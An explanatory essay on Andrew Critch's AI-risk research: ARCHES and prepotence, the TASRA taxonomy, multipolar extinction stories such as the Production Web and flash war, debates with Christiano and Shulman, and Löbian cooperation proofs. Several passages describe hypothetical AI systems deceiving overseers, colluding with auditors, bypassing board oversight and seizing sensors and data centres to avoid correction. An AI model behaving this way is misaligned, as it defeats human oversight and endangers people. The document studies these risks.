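# Andrew Critch on multipolar AI risk, Löbian cooperation and pivotal processes

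## Who Andrew Critch is and how he classifies the risks from AI

Andrew Critch is a mathematician from Newfoundland, Canada, who works on AI safety at the University of California, Berkeley. Much of the research in his field is about how to make one powerful AI system do what its makers want. Critch argues that even if engineers solve that problem, the combined behaviour of many AI systems, companies and states could cause human extinction. For his doctorate at Berkeley, which he finished in 2013, he applied algebraic geometry (the geometry of polynomial equations) to statistics and machine learning. During his doctorate he also co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches decision-making. He then worked as an algorithmic stock trader at Jane Street Capital, and from 2015 to 2017 he was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that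 studies the theory of advanced AI.

Critch has worked at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) since 2017, but only about one day a week since 2022. His main job is in business, and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists him as chief executive and co-founder of Encultured AI, which now trades as HealthcareAgents. He also founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that helps research groups with their operations, and advises the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose system for distributing donations he designed.

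An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its users or developers intend. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In unipolar accounts of AGI's arrival, one company, state or system gets so far ahead that its choices determine the outcome. In a multipolar world, several AI-enabled powers act at once, and the outcome depends on how they trade, compete and fight. Critch writes mostly about the multipolar case, and each of his classifications of risk includes it.

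### ARCHES and the idea of prepotent AI

Critch and David Krueger, then a machine-learning researcher at the Université de Montréal, knew of no technical research agenda that discussed extinction from AI at length, so they wrote one. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES, 2020) covers twenty-nine research directions, each with a note on how it might backfire.

Critch and Krueger chose the phrase "existential safety" because the subject only partly overlaps with ordinary AI safety. A self-driving car that kills a pedestrian is a safety problem but does not threaten the species. A biased or unaccountable system may not count as a safety problem today, but fairness and accountability could affect whether humanity survives once such systems help run the world. Techniques that work on weak systems but fail on strong ones are also a concern because they create false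 confidence. Critch and Krueger also limited existential risk to extinction, leaving out stagnation and other ruined futures, because people can agree far more easily on what extinction is than on what would benefit humanity.

Critch and Krueger's central concept is prepotence. They call an AI technology prepotent if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, agriculture and industry included, and no group of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse the transformation, even if all of them agreed to try. This is a lower threshold of danger than "superintelligence", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. A fairly narrow ability might be enough, just as a virus can kill a far more intelligent animal because it only has to overcome the immune system. For example, an AI system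 could outdo the world's scientists and engineers at research, copy itself and consume resources faster than people could respond, or persuade nations to hand over control.

On his web page about *ARCHES*, Critch gives a looser definition of prepotent AI, which also covers AI that is merely very difficult to turn off through coordinated human effort. Under the strict definition, a system is not prepotent if everyone acting together could switch it off, however unlikely they are to do so. The difference matters because much of Critch's later work is about people failing to act together.

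Prepotence does not by itself imply extinction, so Critch and Krueger connect the two with what they call the human fragility argument. People need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines already operate under the sea and on Mars. Most possible states of the planet would kill us, so a technology that unstoppably transforms it, with no special effort to protect people, probably would as well. The argument's weakness is that it treats the technology as something like a random draw, when engineers design it deliberately. Critch and Krueger accept this and leave open how much care would be enough. They cite the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that tightly coupled complex systems fail catastrophically by default, but also research on organisations that have run hazardous systems for decades without incident.

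How might anyone come to deploy a prepotent system that humanity cannot survive? Critch and Krueger sort the possibilities by who developed it and what they knew:

- No single team built it. One group runs a powerful system that lacks some key ability, another group publishes an algorithm that supplies the ability, and the first system picks it up.
- One team built it and failed to see that it was, or would become, prepotent.
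- The team saw that much and wrongly believed the system was aligned.
- The team knew of the danger but lost control of the system, for instance through an accident or a theft.
- The team deployed it willingly, out of indifference, malice or confusion.

They also describe four social conditions that make these five more likely. Developers may race each other and skimp on safety. Machines may displace so many people from the economy that people have nothing to bargain with. People may lose skills as machines take over their work. And public debate about the danger may become too alarmist, partisan or secretive to be useful.

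### One human and one system, or many of each

ARCHES's other lasting contribution is to treat the use of AI as delegation and classify it by the number of human stakeholders and AI systems involved. In "single/single" delegation, one person, or an institution united enough to count as one, relies on one AI system. "Single/multi" means one stakeholder with many systems, "multi/single" means many stakeholders sharing one system, and "multi/multi" means many of both. Critch and Krueger observed that most technical research on catastrophic risk had addressed single/single delegation.

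Critch and Krueger expect that case to be short-lived, a prediction they call the multiplicity thesis. Once a powerful system exists, outsiders will want a share in controlling it, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and rivals will try to reproduce their work. The thesis doesn't depend on any assumption about the AI's motives.

Their example of what can then go wrong is the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' trading algorithms interacted in a way that sent prices plunging. If each firm's program had followed its owner's instructions exactly, every firm would have solved its single/single problem, but the crash would have been just as possible because it came from how the programs reacted to one another. The episode is good evidence that systems can fail together even when each one does what its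 owner wants. It is only weak evidence that such a failure could be permanent, since people stepped in afterwards and the market recovered.

Critch and Krueger also give the optimistic case that people may manage powerful AI by political means, without new technical tools. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in 1987 to ban certain industrial chemicals, only fourteen years after scientists discovered that the chemicals damage the ozone layer. Critch and Krueger make the value judgement that it is wise to work out multi/multi problems in technical detail before the world is unstable enough to need the answers, but they don't predict whether political means will be enough.

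### Which research is worth doing

A researcher who accepts that judgement might pick different topics. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) rated established research fields by how much contributing to each, or learning from it, might reduce the risk. He posted the ratings on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for alignment researchers, many of whom had devoted their careers to work he rated low. He wrote that contributions to alignment were "generally unhelpful to existential safety". He judged that research on keeping systems reliable in conditions unlike their training had high educational value but little direct value.

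He thought much better of computational social choice, which studies how algorithms can combine many people's preferences into one decision. He argued that if everyone has an AI that serves them faithfully, society will speed up and become harder to understand. Eventually humans will be unable to monitor it, and only algorithms will be fast enough to hold other algorithms to account. Somebody will then have to decide whose interests the supervising algorithms serve, and he thought existing laws and governments were not developed enough to manage such an economy stably.

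Critch ranked multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several AI systems learn in a shared environment, far below social choice. Teaching separately trained systems to cooperate could prevent destructive conflicts between fleets of machines, but it could also help the machines cooperate with each other and exclude people.

Critch expected technical work to help mainly by anticipating, legitimizing and fulfilling what he called governance demands. A government cannot easily require fair or interpretable AI until researchers have made some progress on building it. Daniel Filan objected in the comments that many demands for accountability are unjust or useless, as when established companies capture their regulator and use it to shut out competitors. Critch replied that the first rules matter because they start a process, and that the European Union's data protection law, for all its flaws,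 had begun to let the public weigh in on what technology companies may build.

The sharpest criticism came from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who made two arguments. First, developers weigh reliability against speed and other qualities when deciding whether to release a system, so better reliability research should make products more reliable. Second, if single/single alignment works, firms and governments can use aligned AI much as individuals do, and systems that represent different people can interact through markets and democracies. He asked what technical problem would then remain.

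On the first part, Critch answered that companies decide when to release a product mainly by whether it is reliable enough, so progress mostly brings the release date forward. On the second, he argued that "turning up the volume" on everyone's individual agency does not make society healthier, and may hurry it towards a destructive outcome. He said an AI system has to fit into society by being transparent, legibly beneficial and legibly fair, or people will fight over what it is doing and for whom. He thought such systems were necessary to bring existential risk below about 3% or 1%.

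Another commenter, Sammy Martin, defended the ranking by saying that the multi-stakeholder approach was relatively neglected. Christiano replied that neglect could not explain the ranking, since Critch seemed to think this work was more important even before considering how few people did it. Christiano's reading is fair, because Critch said he put the plurality of his probability of existential failure on problems other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators. Someone with a different estimate could accept all of Critch's reasoning about social choice and still work on alignment first.

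### TASRA and the question of who is responsible

*TASRA*, "a Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI" (Critch and Russell, 2023), widened the subject from extinction to any harm on the scale of a society. Critch wrote it with Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who founded CHAI. They borrowed their method from fault tree analysis, in which safety engineers start from the failure they fear and branch on one question after another until the branches cover every case. Their first question is whether there is anyone in particular to hold accountable, which is close to the question that opened the list in ARCHES.

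| Question, in order | Answer | Type of harm | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is one unified group primarily accountable for the technology? | No | 1. Diffusion of responsibility | Employers and police use the same public algorithm to predict arrests. People it flags lose work, some turn to theft, and their arrests confirm the predictions. |
| Did the creators expect a major impact on society? | No | 2. Bigger than expected | An advice chatbot reaches over half of people in their twenties. It tells whole groups of friends to get away from their stressors, and they quit their jobs together. |
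| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | No | 3. Worse than expected | An email assistant gets more approval when it makes users nervous, and a large part of the population grows anxious and distrustful. |
| Did they intend harm? | No | 4. Willful indifference | A company's testing software finds that it gains users by causing problems that only the company's tools can solve. Managers never find a convenient time to fix it. |
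| Were they acting for a state? | No | 5. Criminal weaponization | Criminals convert delivery drones to carry explosives. |
| Were they acting for a state? | Yes | 6. State weaponization | A government turns military drones on people. |

The email assistant and the testing software have the same technical fault. Each learns to increase use of the product, which is a poor measure of benefit, and ends up causing trouble for the people it serves. Critch and Russell still classify them separately, because the remedies differ. The makers of the email assistant wish they had asked users how they felt, so they would be helped by better measurement and by designs in which the system starts out uncertain about what the user wants and learns it from the user's behaviour. The testing company has heard the complaints and is making money. An outside audit finds no conclusive evidence against it, because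 nobody can interpret the software. Only enforceable rules, together with systems that an auditor can understand, would change what the company does.

Type 1 harms have no single party that rules could target. Each firm in the 2010 flash crash could have passed an inspection, yet the market lost over a trillion dollars in minutes. Critch and Russell conclude that some institution will eventually have to monitor how algorithms interact across the whole world economy and check that humanity can still shut them down or redirect them. Their most elaborate type 1 story is the Production Web, in which automated companies trade with each other until they no longer need people. An earlier taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy assumed that the creators of a dangerous system share one intention, so it could not classify harms like these.

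Critch and Russell admit that a classification isn't good just because it covers every case, since sorting disasters by whether the day of the month is a prime number would do that too. Their own scheme also fits some cases imperfectly. Its questions concern the creators of a technology, but the people who built the delivery drones meant no harm, and criminals misused the drones only later. Read literally, the tree would put the drones under type 2 or type 3. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database built from existing classifications, nevertheless includes the scheme.

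TASRA also has no branch for an AI system with harmful intentions of its own. Critch and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, add one in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which they wrote for readers who hear warnings of extinction and ask "But how?" They suppose that AI has led to the killing of all or almost all humans, and classify the outcomes by who, if anyone, intended to kill: nobody, a state, an institution, a few individuals, or the AI itself. An intention to kill some people is enough to count. In their story about states, governments program fleets of drones to retaliate whenever an enemy crosses a line, and the exchanges escalate until nearly everyone is dead. In the story where nobody intends to kill, robots win legal rights and come to dominate the economy, solar panels replace farmland, and people starve. The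 stories make each category imaginable, but Critch and Tsimerman do not estimate how likely any of them is.

### Why a technical advance is not safe in itself

In a June 2024 post titled *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, Critch argued that people can misuse any advance in AI safety or alignment. Whether an idea makes humanity safer therefore depends on the human environment it enters, including who holds the technology and what they want. For example, an AI that reliably does what its user intends is a triumph of alignment, but its user can ask it to help write the code for an unsafe AGI. Companies also use such advances almost immediately in their products and their own development tools, so safety research usually speeds up the arrival of powerful AI. Critch did not say that this is always bad, and he was glad that OpenAI had released GPT-4 quickly, because it helped the public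 grasp what was coming. He offered no simple rule for picking safe topics, but wrote that researchers have to think through who will receive their ideas and what those people will do with them.

The commenter with the best objection agreed that alignment can succeed and things can still go wrong, as when an obedient AI helps its user do something terrible. But if AI destroying the world because nobody could specify its goals properly is a much larger danger than AI obeying the wrong people, the commenter argued, then research on obedience helps on average, whoever uses it and even if it speeds things up. The commenter thought Critch had presented the consequences of his own beliefs about AI as if they exposed a logical mistake in other people's.

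Critch's literal claim still holds despite this, since work that helps on average is not guaranteed to help. His advice to researchers is less well supported. Someone who thinks misaligned AI is by far the greater danger already has a rough social model, in which almost any user controlling AI is better than no one controlling it, and the post gives no estimate of the two dangers for that person to dispute. Christiano had made a similar complaint about the 2020 ranking. He suspected that most of its unusual conclusions came from unusual estimates of how large the various risks are, and said an argument about those sizes was the main thing that would change his mind.

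## How humanity could be lost with no single AI system to blame

In his 2020 ranking of research fields, Critch favoured problems with many stakeholders but didn't describe how those problems could kill everyone. He described several ways in March 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In each scenario, humanity dies out because of AI, but no single person, company or machine is the cause.

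A robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, is a process among many agents that tends to continue no matter which agents carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. The people in front choose the route, but different people may take the lead along the way, so the process is also agent-agnostic. Anyone who wants to keep one member of the group away from the restaurant may find it easier to talk the whole group out of going.

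Critch thinks the same may be true of some routes to extinction. Aligning or shutting down a particular AI system or company might leave the process running, and might be harder than changing the structure of society around it. He doesn't think all such processes are bad. The organisations with long safety records that he and Krueger cited in ARCHES rely on routines that don't depend on any one employee, and he wants AI developers to learn from them.

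### The Production Web

Critch's main example is the Production Web, which he later reused in TASRA. Version 1a begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing software firms turn it into "management assistants" that study a company's cash flow, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff and settle conflicts between employees without them. It spreads through nearly every industry, and companies that don't adopt it fall behind.

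The most automated companies negotiate fastest, and they increasingly trade with each other. Firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities join manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, until the network needs no input from companies outside it. One company in the network builds an engineering assistant that can also upgrade the management software. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their human workers, who leave with very generous retirement packages.

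For a while people do well, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. Because human-run banks are too slow for them, the companies switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or only appeasing it. The courts are little help, since they judge antitrust cases by whether consumers are worse off. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, their facilities are everywhere, heavily defended and essential to daily life. The companies then gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which people need but machines don't.

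Critch also tells two variations of the story. In version 1b, the first product is a coding assistant, so engineers lose their jobs before managers do. A company already in the web later builds the management software, which decides what to make next and instructs the coding assistants. In version 1c, managers again lose their jobs first, but some banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand regular reports on how the companies' spending benefits society. Some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries follow or lose influence. Some citizens appeal for a shutdown, but governments can't find a way to do it without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

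Critch thinks all three versions end the same way because of competitive pressure to produce, which he describes as a control loop. A control loop keeps correcting a system towards one result, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Here, wherever people are the slow part of production, a company that replaces them gains on one that doesn't. If Critch is right, a forecaster could predict that machines will displace people without knowing whether managers or engineers will go first, or whether automated banks will displace the old ones or the old ones will automate.

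Critch wrote all three endings himself, so their agreement is not evidence about real economies. He suggested that if readers find the stories easy to picture, it is because they already find the market forces realistic. One commenter, who assigns the post to everyone they mentor in alignment, still doubted Critch's assumption that much of the economy always makes the most efficient change. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can turn against automation.

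In a much faster version, a fictional company releases software for creating decentralized autonomous organizations, programs that broker business deals and keep a share of the profits. Within five months, these organizations have deals with almost every major company. They win people over with free houses and favourable news, and in the second year they start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Critch took no position on how fast this could happen. He included fast stories partly because machines make most of the decisions in them, so a computer scientist can specify more of the process in technical terms.

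A different process drives what Critch calls a flash war. Two countries use AI to monitor each other's weapons, and each threatens to annihilate the other if attacked. Then a detector malfunctions. In one version the machines retaliate automatically, in the other human officers retaliate as their orders require, and everyone dies in both. It's fair to call this an accident, and better detectors would make it less likely, but it also required two governments that answered threats with threats and had no way to de-escalate.

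Critch proposes two kinds of remedy. One is to make sure that every AI system and company has strong enough preferences against marginalizing or killing humans. The other is to change how these agents interact, by reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introducing demonstrably more cooperative ways of dealing with each other. He thinks both are valuable and arguably necessary, though he admitted that someone still had to work out what level of pressure is tolerable in any given industry.

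### Would companies run by aligned AI do this?

In the comments, Christiano asked why any company in the story would maximize production if its AI were aligned with its shareholders. Such a company would also automate fully, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could. But it could then pay the proceeds to its shareholders or spend them as the shareholders wished, because competition may force a company to produce but doesn't determine what it does with the wealth. People already make many things only as a means to something else, and in his view most of that effort still turns into things people want.

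He raised the same problem at each stage of the story. He asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't explain to the board what was happening. He also asked why, if food and oxygen were running short, aligned machines wouldn't work as hard to secure them as they work to supply the factories with electricity.

Christiano thought the cost of looking after people was tiny. He roughly estimated that if one owner reinvests 95% of their income and lives on the rest, while everyone else reinvests 99%, that owner's share of the world falls by only about half as the economy grows 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the fraction reinvested, the loss is smaller, about a third. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, added that people whose AI is aligned but bad at cooperating could ask it to design AI that cooperates better.

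Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree, and that Christiano was treating it as something a system either has or lacks. A system that gets each step right 99.99% of the time will almost certainly go wrong somewhere in a million steps. He imagined an automated chief executive that at first meets its board regularly to check that it's doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to skip them. It warns that its decisions will match their wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but the boards never agree to stop, partly because of antitrust law.

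Christiano thought this system was clearly misaligned. He wrote that an AI that keeps its owners happy with each decision while drifting further from what they really want is a "paradigm example" of the failure that alignment researchers are trying to prevent. Critch's description of the Production Web supports this view. He wrote that the companies' true objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters left over from early training, and he conceded in the thread that this made them "imperfectly aligned".

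In April 2021 Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, set in a very similar world. Machines run the factories, design the weapons and manage the investments, and neither the United States nor China dares to stop alone. People can no longer judge the machines' plans, so they judge the results. Early systems cheat. A financial adviser puts its client into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors. People respond by adding auditors, cameras and penalties for fraud discovered later. This works for years, but it trains the machines to make sure nobody ever reports a problem. Eventually they take over the sensors and data centres, feed themselves good news forever, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

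Christiano said that every machine in this story is misaligned, because each is searching for plans that people will approve of in hindsight, whatever is really happening. "Outer" in the title refers to a fault in the goal that training rewards. He also said that the story made alignment harder, and society more competent, than he expected. Rohin Shah, who summarized both stories in the *Alignment Newsletter*, found them very similar and thought each depended on both an alignment failure and a coordination failure. He thought that neither story would be very plausible if people greatly reduced either failure. Critch agreed.

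Christiano also asked what advantage ruthless people would have, since people who care about human flourishing can invest for future influence just as people who care only about power do. Critch answered that the easiest way for people who care about flourishing to gain influence would often be to fund or copy the power-seekers' companies and methods. Those companies would then cooperate unusually well because their goals are simple and alike. Christiano asked for a concrete case. He pointed out that an American manufacturer that gave its know-how to Chinese rivals would lose money, so competition should eliminate that kind of cooperation. Critch suggested that two monopolies might charge each other less if both gained by it. They did not settle the question.

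Carl Shulman, who also studies AI risk, doubted that governments would stand by. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produce about 40% of the world's output and have an even larger share of its AI and computing industries. He argued that they regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons far less serious than extinction, and that aligned AI advisers would tell their leaders that they were about to die along with everyone else. Critch put at least a 10% chance on two or more cultures gradually giving up control of their technology until humanity died out, and at most about 3% on a takeover by a single power. Shulman answered that reasonably effective alignment of each system would remove most of the risk in both cases.

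Another commenter described a flash war in which no AI disobeys. Military AI systems that sincerely serve their governments but bargain badly recommend hair-trigger threats, and the governments trust them because they perform so well at other things. Shulman thought that an AI capable enough to be put in charge of nuclear weapons would forecast the disaster. The flash war supports Critch's side better than the Production Web does, because it requires only misplaced trust in a system's competence.

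Some of the dispute is about the word "aligned", because Critch and Christiano both regard the chief executive that skips its meetings as dangerous. Their main disagreement is over how much of a disadvantage a company or country takes on by keeping its AI serving people while rivals cut corners. If Christiano is right that the disadvantage is very small, aligning each system is enough to prevent the Production Web. If it is large in the early years, as Critch believes, owners will give up control a little at a time, each for a sensible reason, and together produce an outcome that none of them wanted. Critch wanted newcomers to work on how AI-run companies and states could bargain their way out of the race, though he did not ask existing alignment researchers to quit.

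### Extinction by industrial dehumanization

By October 2024 Critch also thought that some owners would let this happen because they wouldn't mind. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he predicted that 1–10% of people would knowingly tolerate an economy that was phasing humans out, and would gain power from it until they died too. He calls their attitude "successionism", the acceptance of machines as a species that will replace humanity within our lifetimes. Some successionists dislike humanity or think of AI as its children, and others just care more about their own short-term goals.

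Critch divides industries into two groups. The machine economy makes and maintains machines, and includes mining, materials, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight. The human economy serves people but not machines, and includes healthcare, farming, education and entertainment. "Industrial dehumanization" is the growth of the machine economy at the expense of the human economy until people can't survive. Perfectly obedient AI would not prevent it, because the machines could be obeying successionists, people who want AI to replace humanity.

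Critch gave these probabilities in the post:

| Outcome | Probability | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity loses control of one of the first AGI systems and dies out | 35% | 28 points of this before 2030, with everyone dead before 2040 |
| Humanity survives that stage, then gradually cedes the Earth to AGI and dies out | 50% | 40 points of this between 2030 and 2040, with the last deaths between 2040 and 2050 |
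| Humanity survives | 15% | |

He also gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before the end of 2029. He thought the main thing that could lower the 35% figure was regulation that strictly prohibits fully automated AI research while allowing many other uses of AI. A month later, the podcast listing for Doom Debates' *Andrew Critch vs. Liron Shapira* (2024) again put his estimate of doom at 85%, with the slow route more likely. These numbers are far above those he gave Shulman in 2021. The two sets of estimates don't cover exactly the same events, and his 10% was a minimum, but he had put a unipolar takeover at 3% or less and now gave 35% to losing control of an early AGI.

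Successionism explains how obedient machines could take part in the disaster. It also changes the claim, because at least some people now accept the result, whereas nobody wanted it in the 2021 stories. The evidence for it is thin. Critch estimated from conversations with hundreds of colleagues that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, feel all right about causing human extinction in pursuit of other goals. This is his impression of one profession, and he often raises the subject. One commenter observed that people who would strongly oppose extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power, so the harder task may be getting them to agree that it is coming.

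Critch's remedy is to keep the human economy rich and influential. He wants humanity to achieve lasting "regulatory capture", the kind of hold over lawmakers that a successful industry lobby has. Companies that profit from human wellbeing would do much of the lobbying. He thinks business is neglected compared with technical research and government policy, and cites GPT-4 as a product whose release changed more minds than reports had.

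Critch picked healthcare for reasons besides the good it does patients. A medical AI has to look after people while respecting their autonomy and informed consent, which makes "alignment" something a company can test in practice. Better healthcare in America would also alarm China less than better education or entertainment, either of which could be propaganda. His own company, HealthcareAgents, gathers a patient's medical records, researches a question about their health and helps them prepare for a doctor's appointment.

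Several readers couldn't see how this would work at the scale of the problem. One asked how people would keep regulatory capture once they had no economic, political or military power to enforce it. Critch said he had no model for that, because people must keep some power over machines to survive at all, and they still have some in healthcare as its final customers. Another reader expected the industries run by AI to take so many resources that none would be left for the rest. Critch's answer explains why he wants to protect the human economy, but not how it could grow fast enough to keep up with an economy that has no people to support.

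### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, including Critch's ARCHES co-author David Krueger, made a related case that doesn't depend on successionists. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need them, for instance as workers and taxpayers. As AI takes over those roles, companies and governments have less reason to keep people content, and losing influence in one area makes it harder for people to correct the others. This explains why institutions that treat people well today might stop, which the Production Web leaves unexplained. Because the argument is conceptual, it can't show how strong the effect would be or whether owning shares and voting would be enough to counter it.

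Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied much as Christiano had in 2021. He doubted that people would lose power in this way if developers could align each system with their intentions at little extra cost. He was more worried that a few people would use obedient AI to seize power.

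## How programs that read each other's code can cooperate

Critch's fictional boards each wish the others would watch their AI more closely, but they never agree to do it. They resemble players in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. Critch (2016) used the payoffs below, with the first player's score listed first.

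| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First player defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player 3 points instead of 2 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Two players who care only about their own scores therefore both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each by cooperating.

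The result can change if each player is a program that reads the other's source code before acting. In this kind of game, called an open-source game, designers choose which programs to submit. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither designer would gain by submitting a different one. In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz described a program that cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies of this program cooperate with each other. If one designer switches to any other program, the remaining copy defects and that designer gets at most 1, so neither designer gains by switching.

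One extra space in the code is enough to prevent this cooperation. Two programs that would behave identically defect against each other if their designers formatted them differently or used different programming languages. Critch wanted cooperation to depend on what the opponent will do, regardless of how its designer wrote it.

### Cooperation by proof

Critch's program was called FairBot in 2016 and later DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DUPOC(k), which has the number k built in, searches every string of up to k characters for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. The proofs are in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can express facts about programs as facts about numbers. As long as the system proves only true statements, nobody can exploit DUPOC, because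 it never cooperates with an opponent that is going to defect.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, report asking about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what happens when DUPOC(k) is run against a copy of itself. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% guessed that both copies would defect. The usual reasoning is that one copy must prove that the other will cooperate, which means proving that the other will find a proof that the first will cooperate, and so on forever. By this reasoning, no finite proof could contain every step, so both searches would end without finding a proof.

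In fact the two copies cooperate if k is large enough. The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write ⊢ p for "the system proves p", and □p for the sentence, inside the system, that p has a proof. Löb's theorem is:

If ⊢ (□p → p), then ⊢ p.

According to Löb's theorem, even a sound system can prove "if p has a proof, then p is true" only for sentences p that it already proves.

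A group that included Paul Christiano used the theorem in 2014 to show that two such programs cooperate if they can search forever. Real programs have to stop, so Critch proved a version that keeps track of length. Let □ₙp mean that p has a proof of at most n characters, and let p[k] be a statement about the number k. In the simplified form that he and his colleagues used in 2022, the theorem is:

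If ⊢ (for all k > k₁, □ₙp[k] → p[k]), where n = f(k) and f grows faster than the logarithm of k, then there is a k₂ such that ⊢ (for all k > k₂, p[k]).

The logarithm comes in because writing out the number k takes about log k characters. For two copies of DUPOC, let p[k] be "DUPOC(k) cooperates with its copy", and let f(k) = k. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who reads the code can see that if p[k] has a proof of at most k characters, the search will find it and the program will cooperate. The system can prove this too, so the theorem's condition holds.
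2. Logicians know how to build sentences that refer to themselves. Build a sentence Ψ that amounts to "if Ψ has a short proof, then the copies cooperate", where "short" means within a limit that grows with k but stays far below it.
3. Suppose Ψ has a short proof. The system can check that proof, which establishes the "if" part of Ψ, and combine it with Ψ itself to prove that the copies cooperate. The combined proof is longer, but it still fits within k characters when k is large.
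4. By line 1, the copies then do cooperate. So if Ψ has a short proof, the copies cooperate. That is what Ψ states, so the system has now proved Ψ.
5. The reasoning so far covers all large k at once and has a fixed length. Applying it to one particular k adds only about log k characters, so for large k it counts as a short proof of Ψ. By line 3, a proof of cooperation exists within k characters, and both copies find it.

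None of this works when k is small. DUPOC(10) would defect even against a program that always cooperates, because no proof that the program cooperates fits in ten characters.

Critch showed that programs can cooperate without being copies of each other, which removes the weakness in Tennenholtz's design. He calls a program "G-fair" if it cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, where G is an extra allowance for opponents with long code. He proved that any two such programs cooperate once their limits on proof length are large enough, under mild conditions on G and the proof system. Critch and colleagues also showed that programs that act at random can cooperate. If each cooperates with probability q once it has proved that the other does so with probability at least q, both cooperate at least 2q − 1 of the time, or at least 90% for q = 0.95.

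CUPOD, "cooperate unless proof of defection", is DUPOC with cooperation and defection swapped. The five-line argument above still works after this swap. Two copies of CUPOD with a large k therefore defect against each other, even though CUPOD cooperates by default and never defects against an opponent that is going to cooperate.

Critch and colleagues think something similar could happen to organisations. Two organisations that get along mainly because neither understands the other could turn hostile once they become transparent to each other, if each is ready to defect as soon as it can predict that the other will. They suggest that organisations adopt DUPOC-like policies before becoming transparent. The two could then inspect each other and sign a "cooperative affidavit" stating that each will cooperate once it knows the other will, and that the affidavit itself gives them this knowledge.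 This is an analogy and doesn't follow from the theorem, because an organisation's culture is not a formal proof system.

### Payor's lemma

Löb's theorem is hard to picture because the sentence Ψ has no obvious meaning for the players. In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023), Critch presented a simpler route based on a lemma by James Payor:

If ⊢ (□(□x → x) → x), then ⊢ x.

Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates". In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023), Critch reads □x → x as "the group is trustworthy", meaning that if it verifiably cooperates, then it does cooperate. The lemma's assumption is that the group will cooperate if it can verify that it is trustworthy. The proof takes six lines:

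1. x → (□x → x), because a true statement follows from anything.
2. □x → □(□x → x), because the system can prove line 1 and so can turn any proof of x into a proof of □x → x.
3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), because the system has just proved line 4.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

Critch counted about 18 lines for a version that first proves Löb's theorem. Payor's proof also requires less of the logic. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* points out that the proof never uses the step from "x has a proof" to "it is provable that x has a proof".

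A commenter noticed that these agents would also cooperate if they could prove that no argument for cooperation exists, which seems self-destructive. A reply in the thread said they can never prove this, because a consistent system can never prove that a statement has no proof. But it can prove that a statement has no proof up to a given length, so the problem may still arise for programs with a limited search. The lemma sets no limit on proof length, and when Critch posted it, the discussion had only a rough conjecture for a bounded version.

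### What happened to the open problems

Critch and colleagues listed ten open problems in 2022, some about single games between very short programs. In November 2026, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues settled several of them in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*.

Critch and colleagues conjectured that in a game between DUPOC and CUPOD, DUPOC would defect and CUPOD would cooperate. They saw a gap in the natural argument that mirror-image programs must do opposite things, because swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in the programs doesn't swap them inside the proof checker.

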